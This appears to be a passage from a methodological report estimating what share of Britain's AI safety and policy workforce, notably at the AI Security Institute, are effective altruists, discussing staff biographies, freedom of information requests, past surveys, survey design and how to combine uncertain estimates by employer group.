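Suppose the institute fills 40 vacancies in a year, all of them listed on an EA job board. Six recruits found their jobs there, and two of those six are effective altruists. Another six effective altruists heard about their jobs from friends. Although every vacancy was on the board, 15% of the recruits found their jobs there and 20% are effective altruists.

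Effective altruists can also fill vacancies that were never listed on an EA job board. At least four of the eight entries on the institute's own job board in October 2026 were "expressions of interest", which invite people to leave their details in case a suitable job comes up. Recruiters who hire from these lists of names may never advertise the job.

### Where else the staff come from

According to their published biographies, the institute's leaders have worked mostly in government, technology companies and universities. In November 2026 the director was a technology investor who had advised the Prime Minister on AI. One research director ran a laboratory at Oxford and the other came from Google DeepMind. The vice-chair had led the governance team at OpenAI. None of the six biographies mentions an EA organisation, but each is only a sentence or two long, so the coding procedure for staff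 biographies would code all six as unknown.

The leadership has also changed a good deal. The interim director in May 2026 had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and has since been replaced. In September, the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The New York Times reports that other staff came from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, and describes a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. In July 2025 the institute was looking for specialists in AI-assisted crime, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), after the government had shifted its remit towards national security. Effective altruists are not especially common in any of these professions.

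Civil service recruitment figures give a rough idea of who gets policy jobs. In 2024 to 2025, the Civil Service Commission found that 74% of the candidates judged suitable in its senior competitions were already civil servants. Another 13% came from the private sector, 12% from elsewhere in the public sector and 1% from charities. Probably few of the institute's policy staff came straight from EA charities, although nearly all these competitions were for posts at director level or above, and the institute is an unusual employer.

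A person's last employer is a poor guide to how they entered the field. A count by last employer would classify Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, as coming from industry, because he led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he moved because he thought progress on safety was too slow and technical work close to policy was even more short of people than the rest of the field. Effective altruists would recognise the second reason as their test of how neglected a problem is. But people who have never heard of EA also prefer jobs where they are needed, and the post does not mention the movement.

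The two kinds of origin also overlap. If 40 of the 100 technical staff came from companies and ten of those 40 had earlier done an EA-funded fellowship, a count by last employer would miss all ten.

### The contributor list as a sample

The AI Security Institute has no public staff list, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, names 66 contributors. Coders could look up each of them in the way described for staff biographies. At half an hour a person, each coder would need about a week.

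The 66 contributors are not a random sample of staff. None of the 15 people in the Commission's list of exceptional appointments is among them, and the chance that a random 66 of 150 staff would include none of the 15 is about one in 10,000. Much of the Commission's list is made up of software engineers, managers and security specialists, who are presumably less likely to be credited on a research report.

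The institute provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries. The second update to that review names eight institute staff in supporting roles, none of whom is a contributor to the Trends Report either.

Together the three lists have 89 different names, more than McAleese's figure of 75 for the whole institute. They leave out most of the policy and operations staff and everyone who joined in 2026. They probably also omit people from the intelligence agencies, since the Commission leaves out any name that a department has redacted for confidentiality. But some people on the lists have left the institute, including Irving, and a contributor to a report is not necessarily an employee.

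Using only the 66 contributors would probably overstate the EA share, because fellowships mostly train people for research. Suppose coders found an EA-funded fellowship in the careers of 22 of the 66 (33%) and four of the other 23 people (17%), or 26 of 89 overall (29%). If the rate among the remaining 61 staff were 10%, about 32 of the institute's 150 staff (21%) would be former fellows. These rates are invented, but the real ones may well rank in the same order.

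### What a freedom of information request could obtain

Anyone can ask a British public body for information it holds, and two replies from 2024 show roughly what staff information DSIT will release. DSIT gave one requester the number of exceptional appointments in July and August 2024, broken down by grade, and volunteered that many recent ones were technical staff at the institute. Another requester asked for names, job titles and grades. DSIT named the one senior civil servant and withheld the other names as personal data under section 40(2) of the Freedom of Information Act. It also replaced specific job titles with generic ones because the specific titles might identify people.

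A request for the names or CVs of ordinary staff will therefore fail. A request for the number of effective altruists among them will probably fail too, because the Act covers only information that a body already holds and DSIT is unlikely to have asked its staff.

A government department can also refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of work. Finding the previous employer in 150 personnel files would take 25 hours if each file took ten minutes. Asking only about technical staff who joined in 2025 should bring the request under the limit. Even then, DSIT would probably refuse to say how many came from the intelligence agencies, which have their own exemption.

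The most useful figure to request is a count of recruits by how the institute found them. DSIT may well hold this for appointments by exception. After reviewing the exceptions that departments made in the summer of 2024, the Civil Service Commission recommended that the internal case for each one explain how the department had identified the person. The Commission's *Exceptions* reports that by a follow-up in December 2025 about half of civil service organisations had fully implemented its recommendations and the rest had partly done so.

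The institute's recruitment software may record which website each applicant came from, if they applied in the usual way. A good request would ask for the number of technical recruits, non-technical recruits, recruits by exception, and recruits from each recorded source for each year since 2024. It should invite DSIT to merge any category with fewer than five people, so that privacy is not a reason to refuse the whole table.

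A reply of this kind would only partly measure the share under the help definition. It would show, for instance, that someone arrived through the 80,000 Hours job board, but not that they had done a fellowship three years earlier.

### A range for the institute

Former fellows are the easiest group to estimate. GovAI and MATS supplied an estimated 18 recruits to the British field in 2024. They account for 336 of the 647 fellows in Clay's data, so all nine programmes in the data might supply about 35 a year, or 105 from 2024 to 2026. If the institute employs a third of them, in line with its size, it has 35 former fellows among its 150 staff, or 23%. The share would be 12% with half as many former fellows and 47% with twice as many.

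The estimate of 105 could be too high, because some of the other seven programmes probably send few people to Britain and some fellows will have left the field since. It could also be too low, because GovAI more than doubled its intake in 2025 and people who trained before 2024 may work at the institute too. Counting people whose only help was a job advert would raise the 23% to about 38%, if the institute's recruits resemble those in the 2024 example for the whole field.

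The EA Survey implied that about 33% of the national workforce were effective altruists in a loose sense, a figure closer to the identity definition. Staff at charities with EA funding are probably more likely to be effective altruists than staff at the institute. If people in the workforce outside the institute are on average twice as likely to be effective altruists as institute staff, the institute's share is 20% and the share elsewhere is 40%. The institute's share is 14% if they are three times as likely and 33% if they are equally likely. The survey estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.1, so the range around the 20% is 9% to 42%.

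The table's counterfactual figures use the earlier example's assumption that a former fellow would have a 40% chance of being outside the field without EA. No evidence supports a figure for first contact.

| Definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, fellowships only | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Identity, loosely | 9% | 20% | 42% |
| Counterfactual, fellowships only | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| Employer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

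The employer share is zero because taxpayers fund the institute. For the help and identity definitions, a reasonable range is 10 to 45%, with a best guess a little above 20%.

Values near the top of the range are unlikely. For 47% of the staff to be former fellows, the institute would have to employ 70 of the 105, leaving 35 for DeepMind, GovAI, Apollo and every other employer in Britain. The bottom of the range is easier to believe because it needs only 17 or 18 former fellows, though so few would be a little surprising at an institute that does the kind of research MATS trains people for.

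## Asking the workforce directly

People know how they got their jobs, so the simplest method is to ask them. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI safety and policy workers in Britain. The closest surveys date from 2020 to 2024, cover several countries and mostly reached people with ties to effective altruism (EA). They are out of date, but they show which questions work and which mistakes to avoid.

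### Open Philanthropy's survey

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked, or hoped to work, on longtermist causes such as AI, pandemics and the growth of the EA movement. It wanted to learn what had led them to this work so it could decide what to fund. Of the 242 people it invited, 217 (90%) replied. It paid each respondent $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

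Few surveys get as many replies as Open Philanthropy's, but its answers can't be used to estimate the EA share of the workforce because of how it chose invitees. Open Philanthropy asked advisers to suggest people with especially valuable careers who had become promising since mid-2017. It also wanted people who knew EA ideas, or someone in the movement, well enough not to find the questions odd, which would have ruled out almost any researcher with no connection to EA.

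*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) contains little information about Britain. It reports that 8% of respondents had been undergraduates at Oxford and another 8% at Cambridge, but not how many worked in Britain. The answers are also old, and Rose thinks most of the influences they describe took place between 2015 and 2018.

The survey is more useful as a guide to wording questions, because Open Philanthropy asked about influences in several ways. It first asked an open question about what had happened since respondents' teens that most increased the good they could expect to do, and respondents chose their top four answers. Later it showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups, nearly all linked to EA or the rationalist community. Respondents rated how much each had helped or hindered them, then picked the three that had helped most.

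On the open questions, local and student EA groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, but they fell to fourth or seventh when people chose from the list. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th to first or second. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth left an influence out of the four they named themselves, then chose it from the list as a top influence over one they had named. Open Philanthropy suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead.

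Open Philanthropy judged that 45 to 50% of the 867 answers to the open question clearly related to EA. The share of people who gave such answers could be much higher. At the midpoint of 47.5%, about 412 answers related to EA. If the people behind these answers gave four each, there were 103 of them, or 47% of the 217 respondents. If the 412 answers were spread evenly, every respondent gave at least one.

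### The 2023 repeat

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a member of its staff, reports some of the results, which seem to be the newest of their kind. Asked for their top four influences without being shown a list, 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that the funder was supporting. The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%).

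The 60% is probably too high even for the field in 2023, because the funder found some respondents through the same organisations whose influence it was measuring, and respondents knew the funder was running the survey. If, for example, 110 of the 329 came through those organisations and 90% of them named one, then only 45% of the other 219 did. The 110 and the 90% are invented, since the post does not give the number of respondents recruited through each source.

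The open question also misses smaller kinds of help. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, a research-training programme that had supported well over a hundred researchers by then. Many respondents did not do technical work, and others may have thought MATS mattered less than whatever led them to apply. Either way, an estimate under the help definition needs a question specifically about help.

The post adds that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, but that people now more often discover the subject directly. This matters for Britain because, by the estimates used here, its middle workforce (everyone in Britain who works on severe AI risks) grew from about 216 at the end of 2023 to between 410 and 460 by December 2026. Roughly half of today's workers, or more, therefore joined after the survey.

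The post also includes career stories, which its author picked to show that such programmes work. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, read Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, found EA through it, joined the EA group at Cambridge and spoke to an 80,000 Hours adviser. He had expected to go into finance. Another contributor, who came through the Oxford EA group, guesses that the people there made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Both would count under the first-contact and help definitions, but EA appears to have changed Nanda's career much more than hers.

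### Smaller surveys of the field

The organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of EA leaders, surveyed AI safety experts in 2023. They invited 54 from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and GovAI, and 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li, who report the results, warn that the answers reflect the views of experts well known to experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The organisers asked how EA and AI safety should relate, not how the experts had entered the field. Most respondents agreed that EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the brand. If ten of the 19 agreed, the share of all 54 who did could be from 19% to 83%. Respondents were evenly split on whether colleagues outside EA viewed the movement well or badly. In 2024 the organisers put the same statements to 25 attendees. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum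 2024 talent need survey* found no significant change on the brand question, but only a large change would have been detectable in such small groups.

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruiting nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* lists the employers that respondents were willing to name. They include Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but not the AI Security Institute (AISI), GovAI, Apollo Research or Google DeepMind, four of the main British employers.

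One reader of the results had abandoned the questionnaire partway through because it was long and some questions seemed pointless, and expected the respondents to be junior people with more time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. These figures address the concern about experience but not the one about missing employers.

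AE Studio also ran a separate survey of about 250 effective altruists, designed for people who did not do technical alignment work. Comparing the two groups, it found that effective altruists cared more about compassion and alignment researchers more about liberty. But surveying the groups separately leaves out people who belong to both, and those are the people an estimate of the EA share needs to count.

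More recent surveys have asked employers instead. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports the hiring needs of 38 people who run AI safety organisations, and MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Neither survey asked workers how they had entered the field.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Recruiting through EA channels inflates the share because effective altruists are more likely to see the invitation. Suppose 100 of 300 British workers are effective altruists. A post on the EA Forum brings replies from 40 of them and from only 20 of the other 200. Effective altruists are then 67% of respondents but 33% of the workforce. In general,

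observed odds = true odds × (reply rate of effective altruists ÷ reply rate of others)

The odds are the number of effective altruists divided by the number of other people. In the example, they rise from 1:2 to 2:1 because effective altruists are four times as likely to reply.

Distributing a survey through more channels does not necessarily make the sample more representative. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser of an earlier survey says the team shared their survey as widely as they could, but estimates from the timing of replies that half the respondents came from one YouTuber's audience.

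Reluctance to be associated with effective altruism (EA) can lower the share of the workforce that identifies with it in a survey. Rethink Priorities surveyed people involved in EA in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. *FTX community response survey results* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports that 38% of them were less likely to associate with EA because of the bankruptcy. The rate is probably lower among people who work on AI, since respondents who gave longtermist causes a high priority were less inclined to agree. But anyone who had already left the movement in disgust was unlikely to answer.

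Matt, a blogger, complained in 2025 that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 now say they are "EA adjacent". He blames the trauma of FTX but admits he is speculating. Readers suggested other reasons: lost trust in the movement's leaders, disagreement with its views on AI, and the caution of people who now work close to political power. In *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, however, Nanda wrote that he still identifies as an effective altruist.

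Under the identity definition, the estimate should exclude people who say no because they have lost faith in EA, but include those who still hold the view and hide it. In the example, if 15 of the 40 effective altruists who replied said no out of caution, the survey would find 25 of 60, or 42%. This is much closer to the true 33% than 67% was, but only because the false answers happened to offset most of the overrepresentation of effective altruists among respondents.

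A softer question about ideas can help to separate people who identify as effective altruists from those who only share the ideas. In the 2018 EA Survey, Rethink Charity asked people whether they broadly subscribed to the basic ideas of EA, and then whether they could "however loosely" be described as an effective altruist. Whetstone found that 33% of those who accepted the description had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, compared with 5% of those who only subscribed to the ideas. The second group is less committed on average, so counting its members as effective altruists would overstate the share who identify that way. But people who have dropped only the name would be in this group.

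### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would start from a list of staff. A university department or a polling company should run it, because people may change their answers for an EA funder or a hostile campaign group. The invitation should describe the survey as one about careers in AI safety and policy, without mentioning EA, so that people with no interest in the movement do not ignore it.

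Each employer would give the survey team its staff list. An employer that cannot share names, which is probably true of the AISI, could number its staff and send personal survey links to the people whose numbers the team picks at random. People without an employer are harder to find. The team could use lists of grant recipients and members of shared offices, but should report their answers separately, because many of those lists come from EA funders.

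Respondents would choose to take part, and the team could ask for their explicit consent to use data about their beliefs. This is legally much simpler than labelling people from their biographies.

Open Philanthropy's experience shows that the order of questions matters. Respondents should describe how they entered the field in their own words before they see any list, and the question about the label should come last. The table gives one question for each definition.

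| Definition | Question | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | How did you first come across concern about severe risks from AI, and through whom? | Anyone who names an EA person, group or text, with LessWrong counted separately |
| Help | Which of these helped you before your first job in the field? (a list of named bodies, with dates) | Anyone who ticks an EA body, split by kind of help |
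| Employer | Where do you work now, and where was your first job in the field? | Staff of bodies that get more than half their income from EA donors |
| Counterfactual | If you had had no contact with EA people or bodies, how likely is it that you would work in this field today? | 100% minus each person's answer, averaged |
| Identity | Do you consider yourself an effective altruist? (yes; I used to; no) | Anyone who says yes |

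Ruth, the invented researcher, would name her professor, tick the 80,000 Hours job board and her fellowship, and list the AISI and her old charity as employers. She would answer 67% to the counterfactual question and no to the last question. With these answers, she would be counted the same way as before.

The first question needs the words "through whom" because the source of an idea is often ambiguous. The founder of Apollo Research says someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Whether this was an EA route depends partly on who gave it to him.

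The help question should list organisations by name, and the survey team should decide afterwards which ones belong to EA. This matters more since the 2023 advice to drop the EA brand. If an EA-funded fellowship never mentions the movement, a former fellow could honestly say that no EA organisation had helped. The list should also include ordinary routes such as doctoral funding, university careers offices and LinkedIn, so that it does not push respondents towards EA answers.

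The counterfactual question needs a follow-up about timing. Without it, someone who would have entered the field six months later and someone who would have gone into finance might both report that EA made a big difference. The survey could also reuse the five-point engagement question from the EA Survey. Rose kept the wording identical so that the results could be compared with the EA Survey's.

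### Asking without making people confess

People who would hide the effective-altruist label from a pollster might reveal it in a list experiment, where no one can tell who said yes. The survey team randomly splits respondents into two halves. One half sees four ordinary statements, such as "I cycle to work", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus "I consider myself an effective altruist". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means about 40% consider themselves effective altruists.

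The method needs far more people than the British field has. People differ a lot in how many of the ordinary statements are true of them, and this variation can hide the difference the method is trying to measure. With 100 replies, a true share of 40% and a standard deviation of 1 for the ordinary statements, the margin of error is about ±40 points. Even if all 300 people in the field replied, it would be about ±23.

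Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, wastes less information. In one version, each person privately rolls a die, says yes on a one whatever the truth, and otherwise answers honestly. If 50% say yes, then

0.50 = 1/6 + 5/6 × true share, so the true share is 40%

With 100 replies from a workforce of 300, the margin of error using the die is about ±10 points, compared with ±8 for a direct question. Tossing a coin instead would protect respondents' privacy better but raise the margin to about ±17. Some people also distrust the procedure and say no even when the die tells them to say yes, which lowers the estimate.

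For a workforce of this size, I would have an independent team ask everyone directly whether they are effective altruists, then destroy the link between names and answers. The survey could let a random half use a die to mask their individual answers, and treat any large gap between the halves as a sign of concealment. Past fellowships and grants carry less stigma than the effective-altruist label, so people are less likely to hide them.

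### How precise the answer would be

Suppose 100 randomly chosen people out of 300 reply, and the true share is 50%. The standard 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = ±9.8 points

The sample covers a third of the workforce, so its margin of error is smaller than it would be for a sample of the same size from a much larger population. Multiplying by the correction factor, √((300 − 100) ÷ (300 − 1)) = 0.82, reduces the margin to ±8 points. For a workforce of 430, nearer today's size, it would be almost ±9 with the same sample size. The margin for a single employer is wider. If the AISI had 100 of the 300 people and 33 of them replied, its margin would be ±14 points.

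All this assumes that everyone the team picks replies. Suppose instead that the team emails all 300 people, 100 reply and 50 of those took an EA route. The team doesn't know which route the other 200 took. The table compares the range from sampling error alone with the worst-case bounds.

| Replies from 300 people, half of them yes | If the replies are a random sample | If nothing is known about the rest |
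|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 8% to 92% |
| 100 | 42% to 58% | 17% to 83% |
| 200 | 46% to 54% | 33% to 67% |

The worst cases are very unlikely, since they require all the people who didn't reply to be alike. The odds formula gives a more realistic range. If people who took an EA route were twice as likely to reply as others, an observed 50% would mean a true share of 33%. If they were half as likely, it would mean 67%. Adding the sampling error gives a range of about 27% to 73%, nearly three times as wide as the range from sampling error alone. The true share is perhaps more likely to be in the lower half, because Open Philanthropy noticed that the few people who didn't answer its survey tended to be on the edge of its network.

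It is therefore better to sample fewer people and follow up with them more persistently. Suppose the team picks 150 of the 300 at random and gets 120 replies, half of them yes. The worst-case bounds are 40% to 60%, or 34% to 66% with sampling error. If it had emailed everyone and got the same 120 replies, the bounds would have been 20% to 80%. Paying each respondent £150, about what Open Philanthropy paid, would cost £18,000. A ten-minute questionnaire should also have fewer dropouts than AE Studio's did. The team could then look up the biographies of the 30 people who never replied. Every ten it classified would narrow the gap between the bounds by about seven percentage points.

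Employers can refuse too, and paying respondents more won't fix that. If the AISI, with about a third of the workforce, declined to pass on the links, the worst-case bounds would be at least 33 points apart even if everyone else replied. Its agreement matters more than any other employer's, and the team should get it before spending money on anything else.

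## Combining the sources into one range

Until someone runs such a survey, anyone who wants a national figure has to build it from partial evidence. The quality of that evidence depends on the employer, since charities' donors publish their grants and the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes little about its staff. It therefore makes sense to estimate the effective-altruist (EA) share for each type of employer and then combine the results:

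overall share = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n₅s₅) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅)

Here n₁ is the number of people in the first group of employers and s₁ is the EA share among them. Multiplying each share by headcount stops small groups from counting too much. If 100 charity staff are 60% EA and 300 company staff are 20% EA, the overall share is (60 + 60) ÷ 400 = 30%, not the 40% that averaging the two percentages would give.

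### Five groups of employer

The headcounts come from the British rows of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese's September 2025 count, adjusted by the corrections that produced the narrow, middle and broad denominators.

| Group | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charities founded or mainly funded by EA donors | 55 | 93 | 93 |
| AISI | 75 | 110 | 110 |
| Company safety teams | 32 | 67 | 67 |
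| University centres | 9 | 39 | 108 |
| Other policy bodies | 6 | 21 | 286 |
| Total | 177 | 330 | 664 |

In the narrow count, the charities are GovAI, Apollo Research, Forethought, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Geodesic and Formation Research. The companies are Google DeepMind and two start-ups, Conjecture and Aligned AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is among the other policy bodies because it may get only half its income from EA donors. ARIA, the government research funder, is also in that group because no other category fits it better.

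The middle count adds support staff, the campaign group ControlAI and the 110 people McAleese is assumed to have missed. The split of those 110 between groups is a guess: 35 at the AI Security Institute, 35 at companies, 30 at universities, five at the charities and five at other policy bodies. The institute's share is large because it has since reported over 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure. The companies' share is equally large because his count does not separate out the London staff of Anthropic and OpenAI.

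The broad count adds 334 people, mostly officials and academics. Most of them do not work on severe risks, so the estimate needs a separate, lower EA share for this group.

### A low and a high share for each group

The identity column uses the EA Survey's loose definition of an effective altruist, which is someone involved in the movement. Help means a fellowship, a grant or careers advice that the person received before their first job in the field. A job advert alone does not count.

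| Group | Identity | Help | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA charities | 40–80%, assumed | 50–90%, assumed | 65–100%, partly evidence |
| AISI | 9–42%, partly evidence | 12–47%, partly evidence | 0%, evidence |
| Company safety teams | 10–40%, assumed | 10–45%, partly evidence | 0–20%, partly evidence |
| University centres | 5–30%, assumed | 10–40%, assumed | 0–30%, assumed |
| Other policy bodies | 10–50%, assumed | 10–50%, assumed | 0–75%, partly evidence |
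| The 334 added by the broad count | 1–10%, assumed | 1–10%, assumed | 0%, assumed |

Only one of the 18 entries, the 0% for the taxpayer-funded AISI, is based entirely on evidence. The AISI's other two ranges combine published figures with guesses about where former fellows and effective altruists work. The help range includes only fellowships, so it is a little low for this purpose.

The 65% for the charities is the share of the narrow group that remains if Apollo, which employs 19 of the group's 55 people, fails the employer test. The 75% for other policy bodies holds only if ControlAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both pass the test, and the 20% for companies holds only if both start-ups pass. The top of the companies' help range is close to 46%, the upper estimate of former fellows' share of the field worldwide. GovAI lists DeepMind among the places its alumni went in 2025,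 so the true figure is above zero, but the 10% at the bottom of the range is a guess.

The range for the share of charity staff who identify as effective altruists has a large effect on the combined estimate but the least evidence behind it, since nobody has published a count. The charities recruit through the movement's networks, which suggests a high share. But they also employ engineers and administrators with no interest in EA, and some staff have dropped the label since FTX collapsed.

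### The calculation

For the middle denominator under the identity definition, the low figure is

(93 × 40%) + (110 × 9%) + (67 × 10%) + (39 × 5%) + (21 × 10%) = 37.2 + 9.9 + 6.7 + 2.0 + 2.1 ≈ 58 people

58 ÷ 330 ≈ 18%

and the high figure is

(93 × 80%) + (110 × 42%) + (67 × 40%) + (39 × 30%) + (21 × 50%) = 74.4 + 46.2 + 26.8 + 11.7 + 10.5 ≈ 170 people

170 ÷ 330 ≈ 51%

Using the broad denominator means adding 1% of 334 people to the low figure and 10% to the high one, which gives 61 to 203 out of 664. The same method gives the other results.

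| Definition | Narrow (177) | Middle (330) | Broad (664) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 33–94 people, 19–53% | 58–170 people, 18–51% | 61–203 people, 9–31% |
| Help | 41–106 people, 23–60% | 72–192 people, 22–58% | 76–225 people, 11–34% |
| Employer | 36–69 people, 20–39% | 60–134 people, 18–41% | 60–134 people, 9–20% |

The ends of each range assume that every group is at its lowest share or that every group is at its highest. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the middle identity range would narrow from 18–51% to about 26–43%. But they are probably not independent, since a looser definition of an effective altruist, for example, would raise the share in every group. A range of roughly 20 to 50%, around a midpoint of 34%, is therefore safer to quote.

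### Which input matters most

The next table starts from that 34% and changes one thing at a time, leaving the other shares at the middle of their ranges.

| Input changed | Resulting share | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator: broad, middle or narrow | 20%, 34% or 36% | 16 points |
| Definition: employer, identity or help | 29%, 34% or 40% | 11 points |
| EA charities' share, from 40% to 80% | 29% to 40% | 11 points |
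| AISI's share, from 9% to 42% | 29% to 40% | 11 points |
| Companies' share, from 10% to 40% | 31% to 38% | 6 points |
| Universities' share, from 5% to 30% | 33% to 36% | 3 points |
| Company headcount, from 32 to 150 | 36% to 33% | 3 points |
| AISI headcount, from 75 to 150 | 36% to 33% | 2 points |

The choice of denominator affects the estimate more than the AISI's share does, but nearly all of that effect comes from including the 334 people in broader policy and ethics work. If only work on severe risks counts, the narrow and middle denominators give almost the same estimate, and the AISI's share matters far more than the choice between them. So does the charities' share, which gets much less press attention.

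In the broad count, varying the AISI's share changes the result by only about five points. The guess of 300 people at the Turing Institute, in government and in university law and ethics groups matters more. Halving it raises the broad share from 20% to 24%, and doubling it lowers the share to 15%.

The overall share depends surprisingly little on the headcounts. Company teams are among the hardest to count, and Olson calls even the Bloomberg tally "a rough estimate". Yet more than doubling the British company group, from 67 people to 150, lowers the overall share by only about two points, because the companies' share is not far from the average. A headcount error changes the overall share much only when the share of effective altruists among the missing people is very different from everyone else's, as it is for the officials in the broad count.

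### Comparison with the EA Survey

The indirect calculation from the EA Survey gives 33%, with a range of 15 to 70%. The group calculation gives 34%, with a range of 18 to 51%, for the workforce nine months later.

The two midpoints agree partly because one depends on the other. The AISI's identity range comes from the survey's 33%, assuming that people elsewhere in the workforce are twice as likely to be effective altruists. That assumption implies a share of 40% outside the AISI, close to the 39% average for the other four groups in the middle count. But the ranges for those groups are also assumptions, chosen with the survey result already known. Someone who hadn't seen the survey might have put the charities at 30 to 60%, which would lower the midpoint to 30%.

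The difference at the top of the ranges is more informative. If 70% of the 330 were effective altruists, that would be 231 people. Even if all 93 charity staff were effective altruists, so would 58% of everyone at the AISI, the companies, the universities and the other policy bodies have to be. That is hard to believe when the AISI recruits weapons inspectors and people from the intelligence agencies. At the bottom, 15% would be about 50 people, which is little more than half the charity staff even if there were no effective altruists anywhere else. Dividing the workforce by employer therefore helps to rule out both ends of the survey's range, even though it adds little new data.

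Errors in the headcount also affect the two methods differently. If the workforce were really twice the middle estimate, the survey's figure would fall from 33% to about 17%, because the same number of effective altruists would be a smaller share of the total. The group estimate would stay at 34% if McAleese had missed people in every group equally, but would fall to 27% if the missing 330 all worked outside the charities and 20% of them were effective altruists. A large gap between the two methods would therefore be a sign that the headcount was too low, provided that the group shares came from real data.

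### Sources with the same bias

Similar estimates support each other only if their sources can go wrong in different ways. Three surveys that recruit through the same EA channels could all produce an estimate of 67% when the true share is 33%, because they reached the same kind of people.

The same point can be put as a formula. If each of n sources has an error it shares with the others and an error of its own, the typical error of their average is

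√(shared error² + own error² ÷ n)

With a shared error of 15 points and a separate error of 10 for each source, a single source is typically wrong by 18 points, the average of three by 16, and the average of ten by just over 15. If the errors were entirely independent, averaging three sources would cut the typical error from 18 points to about 10.

Many of the sources on the British workforce share a bias of this kind. The EA Survey, the funder's 2023 survey and the 80,000 Hours user survey all found respondents through the movement or the organisations it funds. The 91 employers that 80,000 Hours surveyed about its job board gave it a median score of 8 out of 10, so they are probably not typical of employers who rarely use it. The headcount also draws on some EA-linked data, as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS, one of the fellowships that count as EA help,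 for sharing data on organisations. His data is likely to cover employers that take MATS fellows better than university departments that have never heard of MATS, which would make the EA share look too high.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when their biases run in opposite directions. Counting staff with a marker in their biographies tends to underestimate the EA share, while surveys sent out through EA channels tend to overestimate it. If coders found markers for 30% of staff and such a survey found 40%, the true share would probably lie somewhere between. A freedom of information reply from the AISI's department would be useful for a similar reason, because it would come from personnel records that no EA body had compiled.

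### Current staff and new recruits

The group shares are all for current staff, but some of the evidence is about recruits. Recruits differ from current staff whenever the field changes how it recruits, because people hired under the old pattern stay for years.

Suppose 34% of the 330 people in the middle workforce were effective altruists in September 2025, and that the workforce reached 430 by December 2026. If a tenth of staff leave each year, about 41 will have left in those 15 months, and employers will have hired 141 people. If 20% of those recruits were effective altruists, the new share would be

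(289 × 34% + 141 × 20%) ÷ 430 ≈ 29%

A newspaper could then report 20% and a think tank 29%, and both would be right. The 20% is hypothetical, but a lower share is plausible. About a year and a half after his 2022 count, McAleese commented on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than new EA organisations. The funder's staff also report that more people now discover AI safety directly instead of through the movement.

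The records of new recruits are weak evidence of a decline. Four careers-service and fellowship records, excluding job adverts, accounted for about 24% of Britain's recruits in 2024, while the help share for current staff has a midpoint of 40%. But most of that gap could come from the kinds of help the records leave out.

Recruits can also differ from year to year because the programmes change. In January 2021, 80,000 Hours paused its service of sending candidate lists to employers because early data suggested that careers advice was better value. It later restarted the service, but someone who joined the field in 2022 is very unlikely to have come through it. GovAI now plans to adapt its training for careers outside research and policy, which could raise the EA share among support staff.

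The effective-altruist share of the AISI's staff may move towards the share among its recruits faster than elsewhere. Some staff told The New York Times that working there was a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not expect to stay. Direct hiring may also spread. The Civil Service Commission raised the number of exceptional appointments the institute's department could make and has since extended the approach to other organisations. If those organisations start approaching people they already know of, their recruits could become more like the AISI's.

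New funding could also change the denominator. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, alongside the extra funding for the AISI. Most of the lab's scientists would fall outside the middle workforce because they will work on disease rather than harm from AI, but a count of "AI security" staff might include them by mistake and make the EA share appear to fall.

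### A checklist for published figures

The checklist can be applied to press claims. For example, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AISI's predecessor, was a "small but growing group" that "also contains adherents" of effective altruism.

| Check | What a good figure states | The claim in Byline Times |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which EA route counts, and what evidence is enough | "Adherents", with no test for who is one |
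| Denominator | How many people are in the group, and which jobs it includes | "Small but growing" |
| Date | When both the EA count and the headcount were taken | October 2023, before the AISI opened |
| Source of names | Who supplied the list of people, and how they found them | Campaigners looking for private influence |
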